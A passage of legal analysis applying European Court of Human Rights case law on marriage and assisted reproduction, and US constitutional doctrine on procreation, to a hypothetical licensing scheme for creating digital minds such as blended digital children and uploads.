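A couple in Europe who wanted to raise a blended digital child could try taking their claim to court. The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that European governments signed in 1950, includes a right to found a family, and people who think their government has infringed it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The right is narrow and probably doesn't cover digital minds. But the Court has decided several cases about people who needed official permission to marry, and these are the closest cases in European law to a dispute over a mind-creation licence.

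### The text and its limits

Article 12 gives "men and women of marriageable age" the right "to marry and to found a family", but national laws govern how they exercise it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 12 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) summarizes the case law and explains how the Court reads each phrase. The Court's registry updated the guide on 28 February 2026, and it does not bind the judges.

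The Court treats "men and women" in Article 12 as a deliberate choice of words, because the Convention's other articles mostly grant rights to "everyone". In *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria* (2010), it accepted that the right to marry might not always be limited to different-sex couples, but it left each state to decide whether to allow same-sex marriage, and it has kept that position since.

National law also sets the marriageable age. In 2015 the Court held that Switzerland did not have to recognise the religious marriage of a child of 14. (The phrase would be an awkward one to apply to a digital person who had existed for a week.)

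Under Article 12, only married couples have the right to found a family, so a single woman who wants to run an upload of herself has no claim. The right to marry, however, does not depend on being able to have children.

The Court held in *Šijakova and Others v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2003) that, even for a married couple, the right to found a family does not as such include a right to procreate. Koffeman (2015), in *Morally sensitive issues and cross-border movement in the EU*, reads Article 12 as mainly a duty on states not to interfere when married couples have children. That reading would help someone objecting to a licence, who needs only a right against interference. But Koffeman also describes a 2007 decision, in *S.H. and Others v. Austria*, that makes the reading hard to rely on. The applicants challenged Austria's prohibition on using donated eggs and sperm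 in fertility treatment. Although they were complaining of a prohibition rather than a refusal to help them, the Court held that Article 12 did not apply because it does not cover procreation.

Article 12 does not in itself guarantee a right to adopt either. A married couple may well found a family by adopting a child, but only as national law provides.

### What a state may not do to the right

Although Article 12 closes by referring to national laws, any restriction must serve a legitimate purpose, must not be arbitrary or disproportionate, and must not reduce the right so far that it impairs the right's "very essence". *B. and L. v. the United Kingdom* (2005) illustrates the last condition. A man and his daughter-in-law wanted to marry, but British law forbade it unless both their former spouses had died or Parliament passed an Act for them. The Court thought the deaths unlikely, since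 children tend to outlive their parents. It also gave little weight to the option of applying to Parliament, a costly and exceptional procedure with no discernible rules. A ban can therefore impair the essence of the right even if the law allows exceptions. A temporary ban can also do so, as the Court held in 1987 about a Swiss rule that made some adulterers wait up to three years before remarrying.

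The test is different under Article 8, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere only if its law provides for the interference and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose, such as protecting health or the rights of others. The state has to show a "pressing social need". Although Article 12 has no such list of exceptions, in practice the Court asks less of the state under it. The Court gives states wide latitude, called a margin of appreciation, to decide how to regulate marriage, and intervenes when a restriction is arbitrary or disproportionate. A regulator defending its refusal of a licence would normally prefer to argue under Article 12.

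### Permission to marry

From 2005 the United Kingdom tried to stop sham marriages by requiring many foreign nationals to get the Home Secretary's written permission before marrying outside the Church of England. The Court considered the scheme in *O'Donoghue and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2010). Osita Iwu, a Nigerian living in Northern Ireland, wanted to marry Sinead O'Donoghue, with whom he had a child. At first he did not qualify, because he had no leave to remain in the country. The government relaxed the rules in 2007, but he could not work and could not afford the £295 fee, so officials rejected his application. Friends and family eventually raised the money, and the couple married more than two years after deciding to.

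The Court agreed with the House of Lords that making people apply for permission was "not inherently objectionable", but it condemned the scheme for other reasons. Officials did not decide applications solely on whether the marriage was genuine, although the scheme was supposed to protect genuineness. The early versions excluded whole categories of people without trying to find out whether their relationships were real, and a discretionary exception on compassionate grounds did not remedy this. The fee was high enough to impair the right to marry of someone who could not pay it. A later offer of refunds did not solve the problem, because having to find the money first could still deter people.

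Baroness Hale, one of the judges in the House of Lords, noted that officials granted 12,754 of the first 14,787 applications, about 86 per cent. She took this as a sign that the scheme caught far too many people. The government had considered it too difficult and expensive to tell sham marriages from genuine ones.

In two Polish cases decided on 5 January 2010, officials had examined people's relationships, but in the wrong way. In *Frasik v. Poland* (2010), a man was awaiting trial for raping and threatening his former partner. She forgave him, wanted to marry him and did not want to testify. The trial judge refused to let them marry in the remand centre, saying that it was no place for a wedding and that the couple's sudden decision, after four years together, was an attempt to avoid her having to testify. The Court accepted that the judge could decide whether she had to testify, but said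 that the choice of a spouse was "strictly private and personal" and that Polish law did not forbid a defendant to marry the alleged victim.

In *Jaremowicz v. Poland* (2010), a prisoner wanted to marry a woman he had got to know through smuggled notes while they were in the same prison. Officials refused, calling the relationship "illegal", "very superficial" and "unworthy" from the point of view of his rehabilitation. They gave permission about five months after he had asked, but the Court held that this did not excuse the earlier refusal. The Court again said that requiring a prisoner to get permission was not in itself a breach. Officials could consider order and security in the prison, and even rehabilitation, but they were not entitled to judge the depth of his feelings.

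Roger Delecolle, a Frenchman with assets of about €6 million, was the only one of the four applicants to lose. In 2009, when he was 72, a judge put him under a form of legal supervision at his adoptive daughter's request. He needed his supervisor's permission to marry a friend he had known since 1996. A psychiatrist found that he could consent to marriage but could not deal with its financial consequences. The supervisor and the judge both refused permission. In *Delecolle v. France* (2018), the Court found no violation by six votes to one. It relied on his limited legal capacity, the medical and social reports on him, the French courts' reasons, and his opportunities to be heard and to appeal.

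Judge Nussberger, who dissented, thought the Court should have asked whether the refusal was necessary, as it would under Article 8. She observed that nobody would have objected to the marriage if Delecolle had been poor. The human rights lawyer Cojocariu (2018) complains that the majority checked the procedure but hardly looked at the reasons for the refusal, which included Delecolle's drinking and his spending on his flat. These criticisms seem right. A psychiatrist had found him capable of consenting, and the courts could have looked for a way to protect his money without stopping the wedding. France was already moving away from the rule. On the day of the judgment, AFP's *Mentally disabled win right to freely marry and vote in France* (2018) reported a government promise that people under guardianship would soon be free to marry.

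### A licence that would pass these tests

Even if Article 12 protected the couple's plan to create a digital child, they could not win merely by objecting that the state required prior permission, since the Court has accepted that requirement in all of these cases. They would have to challenge how the licence worked.

A licensing scheme could be faulted for using a criterion that has little to do with the licence's purpose. If the purpose is to protect new minds from miserable lives, officials should decide on evidence about the mind's likely welfare and the care it would get. A rule that excluded everyone on a low income, or everyone without a university post, would resemble the British scheme's blanket exclusions. Metzinger's proposed ban until 2050 would also be hard to defend, although its supporters could distinguish *O'Donoghue*, where the British government could have investigated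 couples but chose not to because of the cost. If nobody yet knows how to tell whether a digital mind will suffer, a regulator cannot investigate individual cases, and a temporary ban looks less arbitrary.

The Polish cases would limit what a panel could ask about the applicants' motives. The panel could fairly ask a laboratory for the rationale that Birch's code requires, but a couple should not have to persuade the panel that their wish for a child is deep enough or that their relationship is worthy of one.

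The panel could still ask the prospective parents how they meant to treat the child. Both parties to a marriage consent to it, and officials who overrule them usually have nobody else to protect. A digital child has no say in its own creation, so a regulator who examines the plans for its upbringing is reviewing a decision that others have made for it. The Court considers children even in marriage cases. When Greece annulled a man's marriage to his former wife's sister, the Court considered whether the ban protected his daughter from confusion or emotional insecurity, and found that it did not. A licensing authority would need to show that its conditions actually protected the new mind.

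A licensing scheme could also breach Article 12 because of its cost or delays. If £295 was too much for Iwu, a £20,000 assessment would be too much for many couples, and the authority would have to waive the fee in advance for people who could not pay. Some time for scrutiny is acceptable, but a year's wait that served no purpose would be hard to defend after *Jaremowicz*. Applicants would need written reasons and an appeal to a court.

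*Delecolle* suggests that an authority with good procedures might get away with poor reasons, but I doubt the Court would be so lenient in the couple's case. It stressed that most of its earlier findings of a violation concerned people with full legal capacity, which Delecolle lacked. The special permission schemes in these cases all applied to limited groups: foreigners, prisoners and people under supervision. The checks that everyone must pass are usually much lighter. A Polish registrar, for example, can refuse to marry a couple only if there is a legal obstacle such as age, bigamy or close kinship. A mind-creation licence that applied to every adult would be safest with a similar closed list of grounds for refusal.

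### Whether Article 12 could reach a digital child

All this assumes that Article 12 applies, and the case law is against that. If the Court would not apply the article to a ban on donated eggs and sperm, it is unlikely to apply it to a mind on a server. The couple might reply that the article refers to founding a family, not to procreating, and that people can found a family without a genetic tie by adopting. This argument is better than the claim that a brain scan is a kind of DNA. But the Court protects adoptive families only as national law provides, and here national law would require the licence.

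Their best precedent is *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002). Goodwin, a transgender woman, could not marry a man because British law still classed her as male. The Court had rejected similar complaints in 1986, 1990 and 1998, accepting that states could use biological criteria to decide who was a man or a woman for the purposes of marriage. In 2002 it reversed its position, reasoning that marriage, medicine and science had changed greatly since the 1950s and that it could no longer assume the words "man" and "woman" referred to purely biological criteria. The judges unanimously upheld her complaints under Articles 8 and 12 (University of London, *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom*).

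The couple could say that the meaning of "family" should develop in the same way. When governments drafted the Convention, nobody could have had a child by scanning two brains, and nobody expected the law to recognise a change of gender. The couple might ask why the law should define a son or daughter by biology if it no longer defines a woman that way.

But *Goodwin* widened the right to marry, not the right to found a family. The Court held that a couple's inability to conceive or bring up a child did not remove their right to marry, which loosened the link between the two halves of the article without enlarging the second. Goodwin also faced a complete bar. In *Delecolle* the Court cited her case as an example of someone deprived of the right to marry under any circumstances, whereas a couple who fail to get a licence remain married and may be able to have or adopt a human child. (An infertile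 couple with no child to adopt would be closer to her position, but the Austrian decision stands in their way too.)

The Court is also reluctant to go far ahead of European governments. In *Schalk and Kopf*, eight years after *Goodwin*, it relied on the lack of a European consensus when it declined to require states to allow same-sex marriage. No European state has a settled practice of treating digital minds as anyone's children, so a couple who asked for a new reading of "family" would have even less support. A court might take a different view in a society where many people were already raising digital children and other laws treated them as sons and daughters.

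For now, the couple's lawyer would do better to rely on Article 8. Koffeman notes that the Court has developed most of its law on reproduction under that article. In *Dickson v. the United Kingdom* (2007), a prisoner and his wife complained that they could not use artificial insemination, and the Court found a violation of Article 8 without examining Article 12 separately.

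## Article 8 and assisted reproduction in the Strasbourg court

Most of the European Court of Human Rights' case law on assisted reproduction falls under Article 8 because it lacks the limits that make Article 12 narrow. Article 8 protects everyone, married or not, and the Court interprets "private life" broadly. In *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), it held that private life includes decisions to become or not to become a parent. In *S.H. and Others v. Austria* (2011), it added that Article 8 protects a couple's right to conceive a child with medical help, although Italy had intervened to argue otherwise. The applicants' claim under Article 12 had already failed.

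### How a claim proceeds

An applicant must first show that the dispute concerns private or family life. The next question is whether the state interfered with that life or breached a positive obligation, meaning a duty to act. The Court has been relaxed about this distinction. It treated *Evans* as a case about positive obligations and *S.H.* as one about interference, and in *Dickson v. the United Kingdom* (2007) it didn't decide, because either way it asks whether the state struck a fair balance between the competing interests. It called the Austrian ban in *S.H.* an interference because the law stopped the couples from using techniques that medicine had already developed. A couple who could not get a mind-creation licence could argue much the same if a firm was ready to scan them and run the result.

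The state then has to justify its rule. It can usually point to a purpose listed in Article 8, since the list includes morals as well as health and the rights of others. Showing that the rule is necessary is harder, and often depends on the margin of appreciation. The Court allows states this margin because it considers that national authorities know their own societies better than international judges do. The margin is narrower when an important part of someone's existence or identity is at stake. It is wider when European states disagree about how much an interest matters or how best to protect it, particularly if the question is morally sensitive. It also tends to be wide when a state has to balance competing rights.

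Cases about having children usually give the court reason to allow the state both a narrow margin of appreciation, because the matter is so important to the applicants, and a wide one, because European parliaments are so divided on it. The legal scholar Carmen Draghici (2024) observes in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of *Procreative Rights in International Law*, that the court usually resolves this conflict in the state's favour.

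### A rule without exceptions

In October 2001, Natallie Evans and her partner, whom the judges called J., were patients at a fertility clinic in Bath when they learned that she had pre-cancerous tumours in both ovaries. Surgeons would have to remove her ovaries, but there was time to collect some eggs first. Evans asked whether the clinic could freeze the eggs unfertilised. It did not offer that procedure, and J. assured her that they would not split up and that he wanted to be the father of her child. The clinic collected and fertilised eleven eggs and stored six embryos. The couple separated the following May, and J. asked the clinic to destroy the embryos.

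British law allowed either Evans or J. to withdraw consent until an embryo was in the womb, with no exception for someone who had no other chance of a genetic child. Evans lost in the English courts and then, by thirteen votes to four, before the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's largest formation. The majority noted that she could still adopt a child or give birth to one conceived from donated eggs and sperm. Her complaint was about genetic parenthood, which Article 8 also covers, but J. had an equal interest in not becoming a genetic parent against his will, and any legal solution would completely defeat one of those interests.

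The majority also accepted that the rule could be absolute, because an absolute rule gave everyone certainty and spared officials from weighing interests that the English Court of Appeal had called "entirely incommensurable". Parliament had adopted the rule after a committee of inquiry, two rounds of published proposals and extensive public consultation. The Court asked whether Parliament had exceeded its margin of appreciation, not whether it could have found a different rule.

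The four dissenters accepted the consent rule in general but thought it was disproportionate for Evans, because J. could still have children with someone else, while she could not have a genetic child with anyone. They also thought the majority should have given some weight to his assurance, without which she might have looked for another way to have a child. This is a strong point about fairness between the two, but a rule that depended on what partners had promised each other in a clinic would be hard to apply.

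The couple who want a blended digital child could end up in the same position. Suppose they have their brains scanned and store the blended file, but separate before anyone runs it. She still wants to go ahead, but she has since had a stroke, so a new scan would not capture the person she was. *Evans* suggests that a licensing law could give her former partner a veto until the mind first runs, with no exception for her. The Court also thought it desirable for states to legislate for the gap between creating an embryo and implanting it. A file can be stored much longer than an embryo, so there is more reason to limit storage time or to ask the couple to confirm their consent before the file is run.

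### A policy stacked against the applicant

Less than eight months after *Evans*, the Grand Chamber found against the United Kingdom for failing to weigh the interests in an individual case. Kirk Dickson was serving a life sentence for murder. He met his wife Lorraine through a prison pen-pal network while she was also in prison. She would be 51 at his earliest possible release, so artificial insemination was their only realistic hope of having a child together.

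The Home Secretary allowed insemination for prisoners only in "exceptional circumstances". He refused the Dicksons because their relationship had never been tested in ordinary life, they seemed to have too little money and support for a child, and Mr Dickson would be absent for much of the childhood. He also feared the public would be concerned that Mr Dickson was escaping part of his punishment. Prisoners had made 28 applications since 1996. Many had lapsed or were still pending, and officials had granted three of the twelve they had decided.

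The Dicksons won by twelve votes to five. The Home Secretary's policy had required them to show both that they could not otherwise conceive and that their case was exceptional. The Court held that this set the threshold so high from the start that nobody could properly balance their interests against the public's. There was no evidence that the Home Secretary had weighed those interests when he wrote the policy, and Parliament had never considered it. Sir Nicolas Bratza, the British judge, had voted for the government when a smaller chamber heard the case, but he explained that he changed his mind because the policy put too heavy a burden on the prisoner.

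The Dicksons also argued that it made no sense to protect a child by preventing its birth, which is close to Robertson's position. The Court did not go that far, and accepted that officials could consider the welfare of any child because "conception of a child was the very object of the exercise". But it said this concern could not justify stopping the Dicksons from trying to conceive, particularly as Lorraine was free and could look after the child until her husband was released.

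*Evans* and *Dickson* are hard to reconcile if the test is whether officials looked at each case individually, because the British consent rule forbade them to. Two differences probably explain the results. Parliament had debated the consent rule at length, whereas the prison policy was a minister's. And the consent rule protected J., while nobody outside the marriage had a comparable right that depended on keeping the Dicksons childless. (The five dissenters in *Dickson* thought it unhelpful to suggest that so small a matter needed an Act of Parliament.)

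Licensing the creation of digital minds would be easier to justify as protecting somebody than the prison policy was. But a regulator who granted licences only in exceptional cases would repeat the feature that led the court to rule against that policy. Birch's scheme does not go that far, because it asks applicants to explain the benefits of their work without requiring their case to be exceptional.

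### Donated eggs and sperm

Of the two married couples in *S.H.*, the first needed in vitro fertilisation with donated sperm, because the wife had blocked fallopian tubes and the husband was infertile. The second needed a donated egg, because the wife produced no eggs, though the husband was fertile. An Austrian law of 1992 prohibited both treatments, but it allowed in vitro fertilisation with a couple's own eggs and sperm. It also allowed a doctor to place donated sperm directly in a woman's body.

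In 2010 a chamber of seven judges found that Austria had discriminated against both couples, by six votes to one for the first and five to two for the second. It held that moral objections could not by themselves justify a complete ban on a technique, and that Austria could address its worries about the exploitation of egg donors and about children with two biological mothers by passing suitable laws. Austrian law allowed both in vitro fertilisation and sperm donation, so the government needed particularly persuasive reasons for forbidding the first couple to combine them. Its main specific reason was that a ban on simple insemination would not work because the procedure was too easy to do privately. The chamber gave efficiency less weight than the couple's interests.

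The government asked for a rehearing, and in 2011 the Grand Chamber reversed the result by thirteen votes to four. It agreed that moral concerns were "not in themselves sufficient reasons for a complete ban", but accepted that Austrian lawmakers had proceeded cautiously, allowing treatments that resembled natural conception and tolerating an old practice that society had come to accept. It saw the resulting rules, which the chamber had found inconsistent, as a compromise. It also noted that Austrians remained free to go abroad for treatment.

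The majority accepted that there was a clear trend across Europe towards allowing donation, but said that this emerging consensus did not rest on settled principles and so did not decisively narrow Austria's margin. They also assessed the law as it stood in 1999, when the Austrian Constitutional Court had upheld it. The dissenters called this artificial, since the court was ruling in 2011. They added that even in 1998 only eight of the 39 countries in a Council of Europe study prohibited egg donation, and only five prohibited sperm donation. They also objected that a right to travel abroad does not resolve a complaint about a ban at home, and that donation could hardly endanger a child's welfare only when it took place in Austria.

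The dissenters seem right about both the trend and the border. Under the majority's approach, the first people to use a new technique will nearly always lose, because no consensus can exist until several countries have allowed it. The majority also said that the effects of rules on artificial procreation may take a long time to appear, so states may understandably be especially careful. That reasoning would also count against someone who wanted to create a digital mind, and it applies more strongly there than it did to donated eggs, which doctors elsewhere in Europe were already using.

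Judge de Gaetano voted with the majority but wanted to go further. He thought *Dickson* had already reduced human procreation to a laboratory technique, and that human dignity might require some prohibitions whatever other countries did. His opinion resembles Kass's, and a judge who shared it would be unlikely to view creating minds on a server more favorably than conceiving children in a laboratory.

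### Screening embryos and giving them to research

The Court's factsheet *Reproductive rights* (2023) summarises two Italian cases that show the limits of a state's wide margin. The couple in *Costa and Pavan v. Italy* (2012) were healthy carriers of cystic fibrosis who wanted their embryos screened so that they would not pass on the disease. Italian law forbade the screening but allowed a woman to end a pregnancy if the foetus had the same disease. The Court found a violation of Article 8, relying particularly on this inconsistency. It distinguished *S.H.* because the Italian couple would use their own eggs and sperm.

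Draghici points out that if the fault lies in forbidding screening while allowing abortion, a country that forbids both may be complying with the Convention. A government could therefore correct the fault by banning abortion too, which would still deny the couple the screening they wanted. Draghici would prefer the Court to recognise an interest in having a healthy child, whatever the country's law on abortion.

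A law on licensing digital minds could contain a similar contradiction. Suppose it forbade the couple to test a blended mind's design for signs of chronic pain, on the ground that parents should not select their children, but allowed them to delete the mind if it was in pain once running. Deletion is a worse way of avoiding suffering than testing, yet the law would allow only deletion. *Costa and Pavan* would be a good precedent against such a law.

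In *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), a woman wanted to donate embryos left over from fertility treatment to scientific research. Her partner had died and she no longer intended to use them for a pregnancy, but Italian law prohibited the donation. The Grand Chamber held that Article 8 applied because the embryos contained her genetic material and so were part of her identity. But it found no violation, because states had a wide margin of appreciation, the Italian legislature had considered both the embryo and the woman's right to decide for herself, and there was no evidence that her partner would have agreed to the donation. The court also rejected her property claim, holding that human embryos are not "possessions".

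In *Parrillo*, the Court accepted the state's interest in protecting embryos without deciding when human life begins. It had already held in *Evans* that the embryos had no right to life. A state may therefore protect something whose moral standing is in dispute. If the same reasoning applied to digital minds, a regulator could impose conditions on creating one without first proving that it would be able to feel. Robertson's presumption would require much more of the regulator.

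### The Austrian egg-freezing ruling

Austria's Constitutional Court has recently been less willing to accept the country's fertility law than Strasbourg was in 2011. The law allowed women to freeze their eggs only if an illness or its treatment seriously threatened their ability to conceive through intercourse. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports in *A European Perspective #1* (2026) that a healthy woman of 36 challenged this restriction under Article 8 and won. WU Wien's *Judikaturseminar Öffentliches Recht* (2025), a university seminar announcement, dates the case to 6 October 2025.

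The judges held that Article 8 protects assisted reproduction treatment and the preparations for it, including the collection and storage of eggs. They accepted that lawmakers had some latitude but found an unconditional ban disproportionate. The government feared that employers and society would press women to postpone having children, according to *Constitutional Court Ends Ban on “Social Egg Freezing”* on the news site The International. The judges thought that this possible pressure did not justify a complete ban. Lawmakers could instead control advertising, set age limits or require counselling. The ban will remain in force until the end of March 2027 so that parliament can write new rules.

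The Constitutional Court's reasoning is stricter than the Grand Chamber's. In *S.H.* the Grand Chamber acknowledged that Austria could have allowed egg donation with safeguards, but still upheld the ban. The Constitutional Court treated the availability of safeguards as a reason to strike the ban down. A national court has less reason to defer because it is judging its own society. The couple might therefore do better in their own country's courts than in Strasbourg, at least if those courts give Article 8 as much force as Austria's did.

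The ruling offers only limited support for a right to create digital minds. The woman would be using her own eggs with a partner's sperm, and the judges saw no ethical objection to that. The health risks of collecting eggs also fall mainly on the woman who chooses to take them, whereas a badly made digital mind would bear the risk of its makers' choice. The ruling is more useful as support for a right to scan a brain than for a right to run the scan. If collecting and storing eggs counts as part of reproduction, scanning a brain and storing the file might count too, and nobody suffers while the file is unused. A government could reasonably leave people free to make and keep scans, and require a licence only to run them.

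### Draghici's catalogue and the Court's caution

Draghici thinks the Strasbourg cases already amount to a first catalogue of procreative rights. Under Article 8, everyone has a right to respect for the decision whether or not to become a genetic parent. Couples have a right to use assisted reproduction and their own stored embryos, and carriers of a serious genetic disease may screen for it. Draghici concedes that these rights are easily overridden, but applicants sometimes win. The Dicksons and the Italian carriers of cystic fibrosis won, and so did a Romanian couple who could not recover their embryos after prosecutors seized them, despite court orders in the couple's favour.

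Draghici's chapter also quotes two less hopeful writers. Alice Margaria argues that the Court has updated its reading of Article 8 only when deciding whether the article applies, not when deciding what states have to do. Richard Ashcroft thinks it is a mistake to expect a system of bioethics to develop from the Convention. The donor cases support Margaria's view, since the Austrian couples established a right to use assisted reproduction but still did not get the treatment.

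Draghici replies that the law can change as more countries allow a technique. When a chamber decides for the applicants and the Grand Chamber reverses it, as in *S.H.*, the chamber's decision may indicate where the law is going. The Constitutional Court's ruling gives this some support, since it too held that safeguards could address most of the concerns about a technique. But the prediction depends on countries becoming more permissive, as they did with sperm and egg donation after doctors had used them for years and people had met the resulting children. If most European states responded to digital minds by licensing or banning them, the consensus would favour the regulator, which would be a different reason for the margin to remain wide.

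Draghici also criticises the Court for accepting the welfare of hypothetical children as a reason to refuse donation or conception after a parent's death. Draghici doubts that those children would be worse off, and cites the philosopher Berge Solberg, whose argument is much the same as Robertson's. This is persuasive for donor conception, because many people grow up happily with a parent who is not genetically related to them. A government defending a licence for digital minds could accept all this and still reply that their creators might set their capacity to suffer, which nobody does for a donor child.

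The Court also often protects families that already exist, even when the parents went abroad to avoid a ban at home. A state may refuse to allow surrogacy, but it must give a child born to a foreign surrogate some way of establishing legal ties with the parents who are raising them. The Court bases this duty on the child's interests. If courts treated digital children similarly, a state could punish a couple for creating one without a licence, but it might still have to recognise the family.

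### The couple and the woman with an upload

The couple would first have to persuade the Court that Article 8 covers a child with no genes. The earlier cases make this difficult. In *Dickson* the Court spoke of the decision to become "genetic parents", and in *S.H.* each couple wanted a child who would be genetically related to one of them. Draghici thinks that conception from both a donated egg and donated sperm still seems to fall outside Article 8. But in the same chapter, Draghici reads later cases as protecting the wish to become a parent in a broader sense, along with the personal development that comes from being one. *Evans* also helps the couple a little. The majority stressed that nothing prevented Evans from becoming a mother "in a social, legal, or even physical sense", which suggests that it would have taken a rule preventing that at least as seriously as the rule it was considering.

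The Court tends to be generous at this stage, so the couple might well pass it. They would then face almost every factor that widens the margin. There is no European consensus on digital minds, the subject is morally sensitive, the technology would be changing quickly, and the state would be acting for a being that could not yet speak for itself. Their strongest reply would be that the margin should be narrower because they had no other way to become parents. Evans lost even though she had no other way to have a genetic child, but her case differs from that of a couple who agree, because J. opposed her and the Court gave his wishes equal weight.

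The applicants could also rely on *Dickson*. If they had the money and time to raise the child, a panel could not easily refuse them merely because their circumstances were less than ideal. It would have a stronger case for refusal if experts had found that blended minds often malfunctioned in ways that caused distress.

A woman who wants to run an upload of herself would have less trouble showing that Article 8 applies. If embryos are part of a person's identity because they contain her genes, a complete scan of her brain must be part of it too. She would not need to call the upload her child or have a husband. But this may not help her much. In *Parrillo*, the applicant had a right to respect for her choice about her embryos, and the state could still overrule it.

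The woman also has less at stake than the couple. The refusal would not prevent her from becoming a parent or change how she lives, and she might be able to keep the scan. She could argue that the margin of appreciation should be narrow because nothing is closer to her identity than her own mind. But the upload would be a different person as soon as it woke. Her interest in her own identity gives her a good reason to object if someone runs her scan against her will, but a weaker reason to create another person who shares her memories.

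A state might reserve licences to create digital minds for couples who meant to raise a child. A single woman could complain that this was discriminatory, but she would probably lose. Draghici explains in the chapter *The Quest for Reproductive Equality* (2024) that states may still decide whether single people and same-sex couples can use donated eggs and sperm. The chapter reports that by 2022, 28 European states allowed medically assisted insemination for single people and 15 allowed it for same-sex couples. If single women cannot insist on a treatment that so many states permit, they are unlikely to be able to insist on a licence for something no state has considered.

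She might try sending the scan to a more permissive country. In *S.H.* the freedom to travel counted in Austria's favour, so a state that allowed the export would find its own rule easier to defend. But the Court might also let a state forbid it. In the French case of *Baret and Caballero* (2023), summarised in the Court's factsheet, one widow wanted to send her dead husband's sperm to Spain, which allows conception after a partner's death, and another wanted to send the embryos she and her husband had stored. France forbade both the procedure and the export. The Court found no violation, accepting that France could stop people from getting round its law. A state would have more reason to forbid the export of a scan, because a file is much easier to smuggle than an embryo, but it would also find the rule harder to enforce.

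### What could still defeat a licence

Under *S.H.*, even a wide margin would not protect a complete ban based only on public distaste. The welfare of the new mind is a better reason, but lawmakers would have to show that they had considered both it and the applicants' interests. The law would be easier to defend if parliament had held an inquiry and published its reasons, as in *Evans*, than if a minister had set the criteria with little deliberation, as in *Dickson*.

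A rule with no exceptions may breach the Convention, but does not always do so. The Court upheld such rules in *Evans*, *S.H.* and the French case. In *Hirst*, which it relied on in *Dickson*, it ruled against Britain's ban on prisoners voting because the ban applied to convicted prisoners whatever their crime or sentence. A ban on running any mind that failed a test for chronic pain would be clearly connected to the harm. A ban on every private creator, however capable, would be harder to connect to it, and after the Austrian egg-freezing ruling a national court might ask why a licence with conditions would not be enough.

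If the law provides for individual decisions, the decision-maker must actually consider each case. In *Dickson*, the court found a violation of Article 8 even though three applications under the policy had succeeded. A regulator facing a similar complaint could not answer it merely by listing a few licences it had granted.

The most likely fault in practice is probably incoherence, because lawmakers would be adding the licence to software laws that were not written to cover minds. A statute might require a couple to prove that their child would be well looked after, but let a company run a million instances of a similar mind without any check because they counted as products. The state could not easily claim to be protecting minds from bad lives while exempting the creator most likely to cause them. It might defend the exemption as a cautious compromise, as Austria did with donor insemination,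 but the Austrian exception covered an old and simple practice that was hard to police, whereas a company's data centre is easier to inspect than a couple's home.

Even a sound licensing law for digital minds would need revision. In *S.H.* the Court found no violation but noted that the Austrian parliament had still not thoroughly reassessed its rules, although the Constitutional Court had warned in 1999 that science and opinion might change. It told states to keep the subject under review. The applicants had waited more than eleven years for that judgment, and the applicant who needed a donated egg was 40 by then. A licensing law could reduce the risk of outdated rules staying in force by lapsing on a set date unless parliament reviewed the evidence again.

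## Procreation under the United States Constitution

The Strasbourg court usually asks whether a state has struck a fair balance, but an American court would first ask whether the applicant has a fundamental right to do what the licence controls. If so, the court applies strict scrutiny, and the state must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If not, the court applies rational basis review, under which the state needs only a reasonable connection between its rule and a legitimate interest, and nearly always wins.

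The Constitution does not mention procreation, so someone who wanted to create a digital mind would have to rely on substantive due process. Under this doctrine, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of "liberty" covers some freedoms the text does not name.

### Sterilisation and contraception

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law under which Oklahoma sterilised people with three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude" but exempted embezzlers. Skinner had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. Under the law, the state could sterilise a stranger who three times took more than $20 from a shop's till, but not a clerk who did the same. The Court ruled against the law because of this unequal treatment. It called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man", but only to explain why it was examining the distinction so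 strictly. It said it was not reconsidering the scope of state power, and it left open whether Oklahoma could fix the law by sterilising embezzlers too.

In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), the Court struck down a ban on giving contraceptives to unmarried people, again on equal protection grounds. Justice Brennan wrote that the right of privacy protects everyone, married or single, from unwarranted intrusion into the decision "whether to bear or beget a child". People who claim a right to reproductive technology often quote this passage. But it was dictum, a remark unnecessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts.

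Neither case decides whether anyone has a right to use technology to have a child. Oklahoma wanted to take away Skinner's existing ability to have children, and the unmarried people in *Eisenstadt* wanted to avoid having them. *Constitutional Considerations*, a chapter of a 1988 report on infertility by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, separates the freedom to procreate, which concerns who may have children, from freedom in procreation, which concerns the methods they may use. *Skinner* bears only on the first. The chapter calls it doubtful that single people had even the freedom to procreate, partly because the Court had recently upheld a law against certain sexual acts. The Court reversed itself on such laws in 2003, so a single woman who wanted to run an upload of herself would at least start in a better position than under Article 12 of the European Convention.

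The Court has said almost nothing since about reproductive technology. In *The Future of Family Planning Is Here. Is the Constitution Ready?*, Cohen counts three Supreme Court decisions that mention in vitro fertilisation, although about 96,000 American children were born through it in 2023. One mention is in a concurrence noting that the technique was not at issue, and another is in a dissent warning of questions to come. In the third case, a unanimous Court used rational basis review to let a state deny survivor benefits to some children conceived after a parent's death. That case was about money, so it reveals little about the freedom to conceive.

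### Fertility doctors and a prisoner

Judge Ann Williams of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois went further in *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (1990). Illinois had made it a crime to experiment on a fetus conceived by fertilising a human egg unless the experiment was therapeutic for that fetus. The law exempted in vitro fertilisation but not embryo transfer, in which a doctor moves an embryo from one woman's womb to another's. Williams held that the law violated women's reproductive privacy. She reasoned that if women have a right to contraceptives, it takes "no great leap of logic" to find a right to a procedure that may bring about a pregnancy.

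Contraception and embryo transfer differ more than Williams allowed. Without contraceptives, a woman may have to go through a pregnancy she doesn't want, whereas being unable to get an embryo transfer leaves her as she was. Williams also relied heavily on *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a right to abortion, and the Supreme Court has since overruled it. The argument from contraception does not depend on *Roe*, but it supports a right to become pregnant, which none of the five applicants is trying to do.

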